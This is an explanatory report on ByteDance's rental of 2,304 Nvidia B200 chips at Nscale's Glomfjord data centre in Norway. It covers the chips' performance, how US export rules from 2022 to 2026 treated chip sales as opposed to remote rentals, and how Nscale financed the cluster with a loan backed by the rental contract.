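# ByteDance's rental of Nvidia B200 chips at Nscale's data centre in Norway

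## The companies, the chips and the report of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had been renting 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at a data centre in Glomfjord, a town in northern Norway. The B200 is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. US rules barred its sale to Chinese companies without a licence but allowed them to rent it abroad. ByteDance rented the chips through a Singapore company, Spring, from Nscale, a British firm that had filed five days before the report to list its shares in New York. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) says the Financial Times found that Spring had brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025. Nscale had not named the customer in the prospectus (Form S-1) it filed with the US Securities and Exchange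 Commission.

The Financial Times described the arrangement as legal, but it was newsworthy because Washington had spent years trying to keep chips of this class away from Chinese companies, and because investors were about to value Nscale, which had earned most of its early income from a Chinese company. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* put Spring's share of that income at $24 million out of $33 million and described it as a regulatory and reputational risk for Nscale. The number of chips and their location come from a loan agreement that Nscale filed with the US regulator. The agreement does not name ByteDance, which the Financial Times identified through its own reporting.

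### The four companies

ByteDance is best known for TikTok, but it also makes AI products, including Trae, a coding tool, and Dola, an AI assistant for markets outside China. It buys a very large amount of computing power. The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans* names it as the biggest customer of DayOne, which operates data centres across South-East Asia. A Bloomberg story of April 2025 in The Edge Singapore cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that ByteDance had told suppliers it planned to spend up to $7 billion on access to Nvidia chips in 2025. If ByteDance spent that much, the $24 million that Nscale received was about a third of one per cent of it.

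Nscale, founded in 2024 and based in London, is a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out chips for AI work. Its revenue rose from $33.0 million in all of 2025 to $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, when it made a net loss of $1.02 billion. CNA's *Nvidia-backed AI cloud firm Nscale reveals revenue surge in US IPO filing* reported signed contracts worth more than $103 billion in total and named Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic as its expected major customers. The Spring contract dates from a time when Nscale was a far smaller business.

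Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI company Firmus mulls US$1.5 billion bond offering after shelving IPO* describes it as the world's largest chipmaker. Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips to rent them out. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's commitments to Nscale had grown to more than $2 billion, plus an $860 million guarantee on the lease of a site in Texas.

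Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company, signed the rental contract with Nscale. The Financial Times identified it as a ByteDance subsidiary from sources close to Nscale and Singapore company records. Seglsten (2026) notes a further clue to its ownership in *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge*, which is that Apple's and Google's app stores list Spring as the developer of Trae and Dola.

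### What a B200 is

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, which requires computing the colour of millions of points at once. AI also requires many parallel calculations. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in large tables. To train the model, a computer repeatedly multiplies these tables by data and adjusts the numbers slightly each time. To run the trained model, it multiplies the same tables by the user's input. A GPU can do thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor can do only a few. "Chip" below means a GPU.

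A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Storing a number in 8 binary digits (bits) instead of 16 makes it less precise, but twice as many numbers fit into the same memory and the chip performs about twice as many operations a second. Developers often accept lower precision for running a model than for training it.

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and its predecessor, the H100, to the Hopper generation. The H100 figures below come from Nvidia's product page. The B200 figures come from Lenovo Press's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU*, a technical guide to the chips that Lenovo builds into its servers.

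| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Rate of reading from memory | 3.35 TB a second | 7.7 TB a second |
| 16-bit speed, dense (trillion operations a second) | about 990 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit speed, dense (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| 8-bit speed, with sparsity (trillion operations a second) | 3,958 | 9,000 |
| Maximum power draw | 700 W | 1,000 W |

On paper, one B200 calculates about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and draws about 1.4 times the power. The larger memory matters nearly as much as the speed. At 8-bit precision each parameter takes up one byte, so the H100's 80 GB can hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters and the B200's 180 GB one of at most 180 billion, minus the working space the calculation needs. A model too big for one chip has to be split across several, which then lose time exchanging results. On the web page for its B200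 server, Nvidia advertises a wider gap than the raw speeds suggest, with three times the H100 server's performance in training models and fifteen times its performance in running them. Both figures are Nvidia's projections for workloads it chose.

Sellers like to quote chip speeds "with sparsity", which are higher than "dense" speeds. Nvidia's chips can skip part of the work when a model's tables contain zeros in a regular pattern, and Nvidia says in its description of the Hopper design that this doubles the performance of the standard operation. Tables without such a pattern get no benefit. Nvidia states in a footnote to the H100 data sheet that the figures are half as high without sparsity, but press reports seldom mention this. Seglsten, for instance, gives the B200's performance as up to 20 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), more than four times the dense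 8-bit speed. That figure is close to the 18 petaflops that Lenovo Press lists for the chip with sparsity at 4-bit precision, its coarsest setting. Chips should be compared by their dense figures, which the US rules also use.

B200s are normally used in groups. Nvidia's standard server holds eight, with 1,440 GB of memory in total, and connects them through NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed link. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives NVLink's speed as 900 gigabytes a second per chip. Data going to a chip in another server passes through a network port that carries up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, about an eighteenth as much. A cluster is a set of these servers on one fast network, with software that lets them share a single job. Much of the skill in building one is in dividing the job so that the slower links don't delay it.

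The 2,304 chips of the Glomfjord cluster would fill 288 eight-chip servers. Nvidia rates its own B200 server at a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw up to about 4.1 megawatts before cooling. SemiAnalysis separately estimates 1.7 kilowatts per chip, all included, which gives a total of 3.9 megawatts. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes Glomfjord as a 30-megawatt site, so the cluster would have needed roughly a seventh of the site's power.

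### Buying a chip and renting its computing power

A company that rents a B200 uses it without taking delivery, while a buyer owns the chip, has it shipped to a chosen site, and decides who may use it and when to sell it. Nscale borrowed money to buy the chips and installed them in its own data centre at Glomfjord, and Spring paid to use them from a distance. Using the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre without receiving the chips is usually called remote access. Nscale's entry in the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/009* (2026) describes the service as "providing computing hardware resources in the form of graphics processing units".

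How much control a customer has depends on what it rents. According to SiliconANGLE, Nscale offers several arrangements. With a "bare-metal" cluster, the customer gets servers without preinstalled software and can set them up almost as an owner would. Other customers rent a cluster on which Nscale has already installed job-scheduling software. A third group pays Nscale to run a model for them and doesn't deal with servers.

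In each case only data passes over the network. A customer training a model sends in code and training data, and gets back progress reports and, at the end, the model. When a customer runs a model, its users' questions go in and the answers come out. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) described an offering document in which Nscale proposed to rent Nvidia chips to firms such as ByteDance, both to train and to operate their models.

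When the contract ends, the chips stay in Norway and the owner can rent them to somebody else. The customer loses access to the chips, and it could never resell them, move them or take one apart to study it. But it keeps whatever it made with them, including any trained models. A trained model is a file of numbers. With 100 billion parameters at 8-bit precision, the file is about 100 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry to China or anywhere else in under a minute and a half. The customer can then run the model for years on any chips with enough memory, including chips it may lawfully buy. Unlike the seller of a chip, the owner of a rented cluster can monitor the machines and cut a customer off. Nscale's lender required the company to monitor how Spring used the chips.

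### Export licences and the measure of a chip's power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which goods need a licence, and for which places, users and uses. They include a long list of goods, the Commerce Control List, and *Part 770* gives official interpretations of entries whose scope is unclear. An exporter applies for a licence for a particular transaction, and BIS grants it, attaches conditions or refuses. Where BIS refuses applications as a matter of policy, the licence requirement has the effect of a ban, though it is not formally one.

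The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first rule against Chinese access to advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and tied it to performance thresholds (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). The Commerce Control List covers such chips under entry 3A090, which BIS rewrote and simplified in a second rule a year later (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Neither rule required a licence merely for renting out chips that were already in a data centre abroad. BIS first covered such rentals in a licensing rule in November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*).

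To apply a threshold, BIS needs one number for each chip. That number is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The regulations give the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip performs per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Data sheets already count each step as two operations, so the calculation from a data sheet is the dense speed multiplied by the bit length, without the factor of 2.

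Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. The dense figure is half that, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832, or about 15,800. For the B200, Nvidia's data sheet lists 72 petaflops at 8-bit precision, also with sparsity, for a board of eight chips. That is 9 petaflops per chip with sparsity and 4.5 petaflops dense, or 4,500 trillion operations a second, and 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. Without the halving, the results would be about 31,700 for the H100 and 72,000 for the B200.

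The formula includes the bit length so that a chip gets the same score at any precision. The B200 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8 and twice as fast at 4, so its score is 36,000 at all three (2,250 × 16, 4,500 × 8 and 9,000 × 4). If a chip's scores do differ between precisions, the highest one counts.

A company that applies for a licence to export AI chips has to state the shipment's combined TPP, the sum of the TPP of every chip in it, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. One server with eight B200s has a combined TPP of 288,000.

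## Why US rules stopped chip sales to Chinese companies but not rentals, 2022 to May 2025

Most of the EAR's requirements apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software or technical information. An export is a shipment out of the United States, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and a transfer (in-country) is a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. BIS based its AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023 on these three events. It had published its view in 2009 that renting out computing power involves none of them, because the provider sends the customer nothing.

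### Computing power as a service

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to firms that let customers run programs on remote computers over the internet. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts one company has described. BIS wrote that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It followed that the provider didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider also didn't count as the exporter of results that a customer took away. The EAR could still apply to any unpublished software or manuals the provider sent the customer.

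BIS kept an exception for weapons. A US person needed a licence to provide even a pure service if they knew it would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so the rule didn't require the provider to be certain.

The letter also discussed one of the EAR's licence exceptions, which let companies export certain computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS said that this condition still applied when the owner used the computers to provide a service outside the EAR. It waived the condition only for pooled systems, because nobody could tell which machine a given user had reached. BIS could therefore restrict remote use by attaching a condition to the hardware at export, and its reason for the waiver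 would hardly apply to a cluster used by a single customer.

BIS repeated its general view five years later. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), it concluded that a foreign customer who uses a program on a US server without downloading it does not receive an export of software. DeButts (2014) counts this as the third such opinion, after those of 2009 and 2011, and concludes that cloud companies could serve customers abroad without export authorisation. These opinions did not concern AI chips, which BIS did not begin to control until 2022.

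### October 2022: chips going to China

In October 2022 BIS created entry 3A090 for the chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. Companies now needed a licence to export or reexport these goods to China, or to transfer them within the country. BIS said it would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. It justified the controls in the Federal Register by saying that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

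The rule also covered some chips made outside the United States using certain US technology or software. Otherwise a foreign factory could have supplied China with the same chips.

The licence requirement for chips depended mainly on where they were going. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in a third country to buy the chips and run them there, and the requirement for China did not apply as long as the chips stayed out of China.

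### October 2023: the ultimate parent

The second rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, required a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and for those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq, it replaced the speed of the links between chips, which BIS had used as a criterion in 2022. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold, and the B200 has a TPP of 36,000, seven and a half times the threshold.

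BIS also added countries to its list of destinations because it feared that buyers elsewhere would pass chips on to China. Mondaq puts the new total at 43 countries, which belong to the EAR's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Norway is in none of the three groups.

The important change for ByteDance was an ownership test. Outside the listed destinations, an exporter now needed a licence if it knew that the chips were "destined for" a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. This report calls such a company a restricted-country company. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary is one, even when it buys chips for a building in Norway.

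In the Federal Register in October 2023, BIS explained that it wanted to stop restricted countries' companies from setting up clouds or data servers abroad to train AI models. It gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider with premises outside China. It imposed no new requirement on remote access, where a Chinese company is only a customer of someone else's cloud. Instead, it asked the public what further rules might be warranted "to address this national security concern relating to AI", and asked cloud providers how they would recognise a customer that was developing a large model.

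### January 2024: a proposal to identify cloud customers

BIS next proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers' identities. IaaS is the rental of basic computing resources such as processing power and storage. The rule's legal basis was a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity from abroad, which predated the chip controls.

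Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that the duty to check customers' identities would have extended to the providers' foreign resellers. Providers and resellers would also have had to report when customers used their services for large AI training. The Secretary of Commerce could then have barred or set conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* compares the identity checks to those US financial institutions carry out on their clients, and notes that the proposal created no immediate obligations.

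The rule would probably not have covered the Norwegian case even if it had been made final, because a British company that rents out its own chips in its own data centre is neither a US provider nor a reseller of a US provider's services.

### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a much broader system, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a licence requirement for the most powerful chips everywhere in the world, to which BIS then made exceptions. A group of allies and partners could receive chips without a licence, and so could buyers of small quantities outside the arms-embargoed countries, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). BIS set quotas for most other countries. It would normally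 approve applications until a country reached its quota, then refuse them. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

Norway and the United Kingdom were both on the list of exempt countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The recipient and its ultimate parent also had to be headquartered in a listed country, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A British company with no foreign parent could therefore have brought B200s to Norway under the exception, while a Singapore company with a Chinese parent could not. The October 2023 rule had the same result for purchases by either company.

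The Diffusion Rule might also have affected a Chinese tenant in Norway through its controls on trained models. BIS wanted to require a licence to send the parameters of certain advanced models to a broad set of countries. The requirement covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including some trained abroad on chips made with US technology, but exempted those whose parameters were already widely available. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* adds that BIS would have denied licences by default for recipients outside the top tier of countries. A Chinese company that trained such a model in Norway could therefore have needed a licence to send its parameters to China.

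The threshold was high for a cluster of Glomfjord's size. At their full dense 16-bit speed, 2,304 B200s perform about 5.2 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would need about 223 days of continuous running to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because real training is slower. ArentFox Schiff also mentions new warning signs, or "red flags", for cloud providers whose customers train large models. These would have given a provider more to check, but a red flag does not by itself prohibit a deal.

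BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, it announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and it told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) therefore described the rule as paused. The formal repeal came only with the November 2026 rule.

### The guidance of May 2025

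On the same day, BIS published three pieces of guidance, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. One listed warning signs that a buyer might divert chips to China, and another covered advanced chips from China. The third covered cloud providers that train AI models for companies from restricted countries.

BIS (2025) presented this third document as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It said a licence might be needed when a supplier delivers chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a restricted-country company, when a provider uses chips it already has for such training, or when a US person supports the training, for instance by working on it. BIS did not list running a finished model as an activity that might need a licence.

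The sentence introducing the three activities in the guidance made the controls conditional on knowledge that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or weapons of mass destruction. Miller & Chevalier's summary suggests that training on behalf of a Chinese party may be enough to trigger the controls, but a Chinese parent alone did not meet this condition. A provider could train a shopping assistant for a Chinese company without a licence, but not a model that it knew was meant for a military intelligence service.

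BIS did go further than the licence requirement by warning that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the company had broken no rule. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive controlled US goods, so a listing could ruin a neocloud that depends on Nvidia. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* observed that BIS had named non-US cloud providers in this warning, whereas its earlier rules and guidance had referred only to US ones.

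BIS also told exporters to look more closely at certain cloud providers. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS stressed those outside Country Group A:1, which includes Norway and the United Kingdom. According to a passage quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, BIS also singled out large data centres because they could give companies from countries of concern access to many chips at once. Hughes Hubbard expected BIS to bring cases arguing that a company had been aware of a high probability of misuse.

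Controls that depend on what a supplier knows may have limited effect. BIS explained in 2022 that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, which makes it harder for a supplier to tell what its product is for. BIS concluded that such controls had become less effective, and used this to argue for stricter rules on chipmaking. Judging how a product is used is even harder for a cloud provider that can't see what its customer is running.

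### A British owner, a Norwegian site and a Singapore tenant

Suppose that in late May 2025 a British company with no foreign parent buys B200s, installs them in Norway and rents them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, which wants to build consumer AI products. The chips are far above the performance threshold, so they are controlled. But Norway is not a listed destination, so shipping them there does not require a licence on the basis of destination.

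The next test is ownership. Nscale, a British company, buys and receives the chips. It will own and house them and decide what happens to them after the contract ends, so on the usual reading of the rules they are destined for Nscale. If ByteDance's subsidiary bought the chips instead, its Chinese parent would matter, even though the subsidiary is based in Singapore.

Under the 2009 opinion, Nscale provides a service when it rents out the chips and exports nothing. The EAR don't require it to ask the tenant's nationality, although a supplier or lender may insist on knowing. If Nscale doesn't know of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, the May 2025 guidance doesn't change this.

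Small changes to the facts produce a different answer.

| What happens instead | Licence needed in May 2025? |
|---|---|
| The British company ships the chips on to China | Yes, because of the destination |
| The Singapore subsidiary buys chips for its own data centre in Norway | Yes, because its ultimate parent is Chinese |
| The British company sells the installed chips to the subsidiary | Yes, as a transfer within Norway to a restricted-country company |
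| The British company puts its chips to training a model for the subsidiary, knowing that it is for military intelligence | Yes, under the controls that the May 2025 guidance describes |
| An American engineer supports that training with the same knowledge | Yes, for the engineer's support |
| The subsidiary rents most of the data centre's computing power for consumer products | Disputed |
| The subsidiary sends an ordinary commercial model from Norway to China | Not under the Diffusion Rule's model controls, which BIS had stopped enforcing |

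The disputed case depends on the meaning of "destined for". In November 2026 BIS stated that the 2023 ownership test already applied if a restricted-country company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports this statement and describes the earlier legal position on remote access as "less settled". The 2023 text gives BIS some support. When BIS extended its control over foreign-made chips that year, it counted a restricted-country company as a party to a deal if the company was the purchaser, the recipient or the "end-user", and a tenant with a whole cluster to itself closely resembles an end user. The 2009 opinion is evidence against BIS's reading, as is BIS's own 2023 request for comments, which would have been odd if the existing rule had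 already covered cloud customers in general.

If BIS's later reading is right, the answer depends on who else uses the data centre. A tenant with 2,304 B200s has all of the centre's computing power if the building holds no other chips, but less than a third if the owner runs another 5,000 B200s there for other customers. The test also depends on what the exporter knew when it shipped the chips. An exporter that shipped them before the owner had found a tenant might not have known about any Chinese user.

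### ByteDance's H100s in Malaysia

ByteDance was already renting Nvidia chips abroad before BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. Aolani Cloud, founded in late 2023 with backing from investors including the Singapore firm K3 Ventures, has leased it servers with H100 chips in Malaysia since February 2025. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a Wall Street Journal report for this. The Journal also reported ByteDance's plan to use about 36,000 B200s there. Aolani said that it complied fully with the export rules and that its customers did not own the chips.

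The Malaysian and Norwegian arrangements have similar legal structures. In both, a cloud company in a third country keeps the hardware and a Chinese group uses it from elsewhere. Under the Diffusion Rule, however, large new shipments to a company like Aolani would generally have needed a licence and counted against a national quota, because Malaysia was not on the list of exempt allies. A British company that owned chips in Norway would have faced no quota.

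The Malaysian lease was not the only rental reported. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, from January 2025, said that Chinese firms such as ByteDance had enjoyed "unfettered access" to GPUs abroad through cloud companies. It distinguished this from smuggling, in which traders re-exported restricted chips to China.

Nvidia defended the practice when the Wall Street Journal asked about Malaysia. A spokesman said that the rules let companies set up and run clouds outside China and other controlled countries "by design". Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* printed a longer version of the statement, in which Nvidia added that the business of those clouds would bring in tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains from a generous reading of the rules, but its account of their effect is largely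 right. BIS let non-Chinese companies build clouds in most of the world and did not generally forbid them to take Chinese customers. Whether the rules were meant to allow this is less clear. In 2023 BIS called the development of powerful models by cloud customers a national security concern and asked how to deal with it, which suggests that it had knowingly left the gap open but had not decided to keep it.

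## The Glomfjord contract and the loan that paid for the chips, 2024 to September 2025

In May 2025 Spring committed to renting 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord, and Nscale borrowed most of the money to buy them. Nscale was then about a year old. It could offer chips so soon because it had taken over a bitcoin-mining business's working site, which had a large power connection.

### From bitcoin to AI

Nscale came out of Arkon Energy, a company that ran data centres for bitcoin mining. Arroyo and Ford report in *AI startup Nscale chases ByteDance deal and US$1.8 billion in debt* that Nscale was founded in May 2024 by Josh Payne, an energy entrepreneur whose previous company built its business on such data centres. Arkon had bought the Glomfjord data centre in September 2022, according to Baxtel's data centre directory entry *Nscale*.

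Bitcoin miners run computers that guess numbers until one meets a target, and the winner receives new coins. The coins sell for the same price everywhere, so a miner's profit depends heavily on the price of electricity. Northern Norway has plenty of hydropower and few people to use it. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) puts the price of electricity in Narvik, where Nscale is building a much larger site, at 4 to 5 cents a unit, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. Glomfjord also runs on hydropower, and Data Center Map's *Nscale Glomfjord AI Data Centre* adds that the cold climate reduces the energy needed for cooling.

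Nscale Glomfjord AS runs the site. Its accounts in Norway's business register (Brønnøysundregistrene, *Årsregnskapet for regnskapsåret 2024*, 2025) show revenue of 155 million kroner in 2023, before Nscale existed, and 195 million (about $18 million) in 2024. In 2024 it spent 112 million kroner on "raw materials and consumables", which for this kind of business is probably mostly electricity. A 30-megawatt site running all year uses about 263 million kilowatt-hours, so 112 million kroner works out at roughly 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the Narvik price.

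Cheap power matters much less for AI chips than for bitcoin mining. At its maximum draw of 4.1 megawatts, excluding cooling, the Glomfjord cluster would use 36 million kilowatt-hours a year. That would cost about $1.6 million at 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and $3.6 million at 10 cents. The $2 million annual difference is small compared with the $140 million that Nscale raised for the hardware.

Glomfjord's existing power supply probably helped Nscale more. At Loughton in England, where Nscale planned a data centre for Microsoft, the authorities do not expect to supply electricity until the 2030s, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says*. Nscale also gained a way to build quickly when it bought Kontena, a maker of prefabricated data centre units, in mid-2024. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*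 reports that a supplier can deliver such units in months, whereas a conventional building takes two to three years, and that Glomfjord was operating with them.

The accounts also show that Nscale Glomfjord's machinery and equipment rose in value from 72 million kroner at the end of 2023 to 688 million (about $60 million) a year later. The company wrote off only 12 million kroner for wear and ageing in 2024, which suggests that most of the new equipment arrived late in the year. It may have included chips for ByteDance, because Arroyo and Ford mention a smaller ByteDance project that began operating in early 2025, but the accounts do not identify the equipment or connect it to that project.

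This expansion left the Norwegian company with heavy debts. It made an operating profit of 18 million kroner in 2024, but interest and other financial costs turned this into a loss of 117 million. At year-end its debts exceeded its assets by 60 million kroner, and it owed financial institutions 426 million that it classed as short-term. A bank would have wanted better security than the company's own finances.

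### From a $2 billion proposal to 2,304 chips

Nscale first sought a much larger deal with ByteDance. In April 2025 Arroyo and Ford described an offering document in which Nscale tried to raise about $2.7 billion. Goldman Sachs bankers were leading a $1.8 billion loan from private lenders, and Nscale wanted another $900 million from preferred and convertible shares. Nscale said in the document that it was finalising a potential $2 billion contract to give ByteDance access to 27,000 GB200s in Norway. The GB200 combines Blackwell GPUs with an ordinary processor, and US rules barred its direct sale to Chinese companies too.

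ByteDance's spokesperson confirmed that the companies had discussed expanding their business but said that talk of $2 billion "significantly overstates the scale of any possible cooperation". Nscale had a motive to present the talks favourably, since it was using them to attract lenders. The contract that Spring signed a few weeks later covered less than a tenth as many chips as the proposal, which supports ByteDance's account, at least for the short term. The contract may have been a first stage of the larger plan or a replacement for it.

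Seglsten, following the Financial Times, dates Spring's commitment to May 2025 but does not give the day, so it is unclear whether the two companies signed before or after 13 May, when BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and issued its guidance for cloud providers. The press accounts also omit the rent, the length of the contract and the date Spring started using the chips.

### The loan and the cost of a chip

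The loan followed on 12 June 2025. Dina describes it as a $105 million agreement with Australia's Macquarie Bank, acting as agent. An agent administers a loan on behalf of the lenders, collecting payments and checking that the borrower keeps to the terms, so other lenders may have supplied part of the money. The agreement refers to the 2,304 B200s and to a cloud services contract between Spring and an Nscale company.

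Tom's Hardware reports that Nscale added $35 million of equity, which is the owners' money and can be repaid only after the lenders are. The loan and equity total $140 million, three quarters of it debt. The table gives the cost per chip and per server, assuming 288 standard servers.

| | Whole cluster | Per chip | Per eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | $105 million | $45,600 | $365,000 |
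| Equity | $35 million | $15,200 | $122,000 |
| Total | $140 million | $60,800 | $486,000 |

The figure of $60,800 is probably well above the price of a bare B200. A working cluster also needs servers, network switches, cables, storage and installation, and the total may include fees or a cash reserve. Epoch AI's estimate for Narvik supports this reading. It projects a capital cost of $3.5 billion for 92 megawatts of computing equipment, or $38 million per megawatt. The Glomfjord cluster, at $140 million for 4.1 megawatts, comes to $34 million per megawatt. The two sites use different equipment, so the match is approximate, but $140 million is a plausible price for a complete system.

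### How a rental contract supports a loan

Banks usually lend to a company based on its past profits or on property they could sell. Nscale had almost no track record, and computer chips lose value quickly. Lenders to neoclouds therefore look first at the customer. If a large company has promised to rent the chips for several years, the lender can expect the loan to be repaid from those payments.

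The first step is the customer's commitment to pay. In a typical contract of this kind, the customer reserves a fixed number of chips for a fixed period and pays for them whether or not it uses them. Otherwise the contract would be worth little to a lender, because the customer could leave as soon as it found a cheaper offer.

Next, the borrower pledges the chips and its rights under the contract as collateral. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take over the chips, collect the customer's rent directly, or both. Arroyo and Ford report that in April 2025 Nscale proposed to back its larger loans in this way, with the chips, the data-centre leases and the customer contracts.

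Lenders often also require a separate company to borrow the money, own the chips and receive the rent. This company has no other business, so the rent does not have to cover losses elsewhere in the group. If the parent fails, its other creditors have a weaker claim on the chips. The arrangement can also protect the parent, because the lender may have no right to demand repayment from the rest of the group unless the parent has guaranteed the loan. Spring's Glomfjord contract was with "an Nscale company", according to Dina, which would fit this arrangement but does not prove that Nscale used it.

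The borrower then draws the money in stages as the hardware arrives, and pays interest only on what it has drawn. Tom's Hardware mentions a "first tranche" of the Glomfjord loan, so Nscale drew it in parts. Once the chips are running, the customer's rent typically goes into an account that the lender partly controls. The money covers running costs and loan instalments first, and the owners get what is left.

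The rent the cluster had to earn depends on the loan's interest rate and length, which the press accounts do not give. Other loans of the time are a rough guide to the rate. CoreWeave, Nscale's largest competitor, borrowed $7.5 billion against chips and other assets in 2024 at 6 percentage points above the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a US benchmark. In April 2025 Nscale hoped to pay 4.5 points above the benchmark on the larger part of its proposed debt. The benchmark was then a little over 4 per cent, so these margins imply total rates of about 9 to 10 per cent. The next table is based on a rate of 10 per cent and equal monthly instalments on the full $105 million.

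| Assumed length of loan | Monthly instalment | Total repaid | Rent needed per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $4.8 million | $116 million | $2.88 |
| 3 years | $3.4 million | $122 million | $2.01 |
| 5 years | $2.2 million | $134 million | $1.33 |

The last column shows the rent that would cover the instalments alone if Spring paid for every chip every hour. Electricity would add only 8 or 9 cents an hour. Staff, repairs and a return on the $35 million of equity would add more. The $24 million that Nscale earned from Spring in 2025 would have paid about seven months of the three-year instalments, although that sum may include income from the smaller project that was already running.

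Nscale later borrowed much larger sums in a similar way. In February 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan backed by chips in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the United Kingdom. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* explains that Nscale could draw the money as it deployed the hardware, and that the chips were for customers who had already signed contracts. In August 2026 Nscale closed two more loans, totalling about $3 billion, for sites in Texas and North Carolina. Both received investment-grade ratings, which rating agencies give to debt they consider relatively safe.

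### If the customer leaves or the law changes

A lender's main worry is that the rent will stop before the borrower has repaid the loan. A customer that chooses to leave early usually owes some or all of the remaining rent, but it may be unable to pay. Spring is a subsidiary, so unless ByteDance guaranteed its payments, Nscale and the lender might have a claim only against Spring's own assets. The press accounts do not mention a guarantee.

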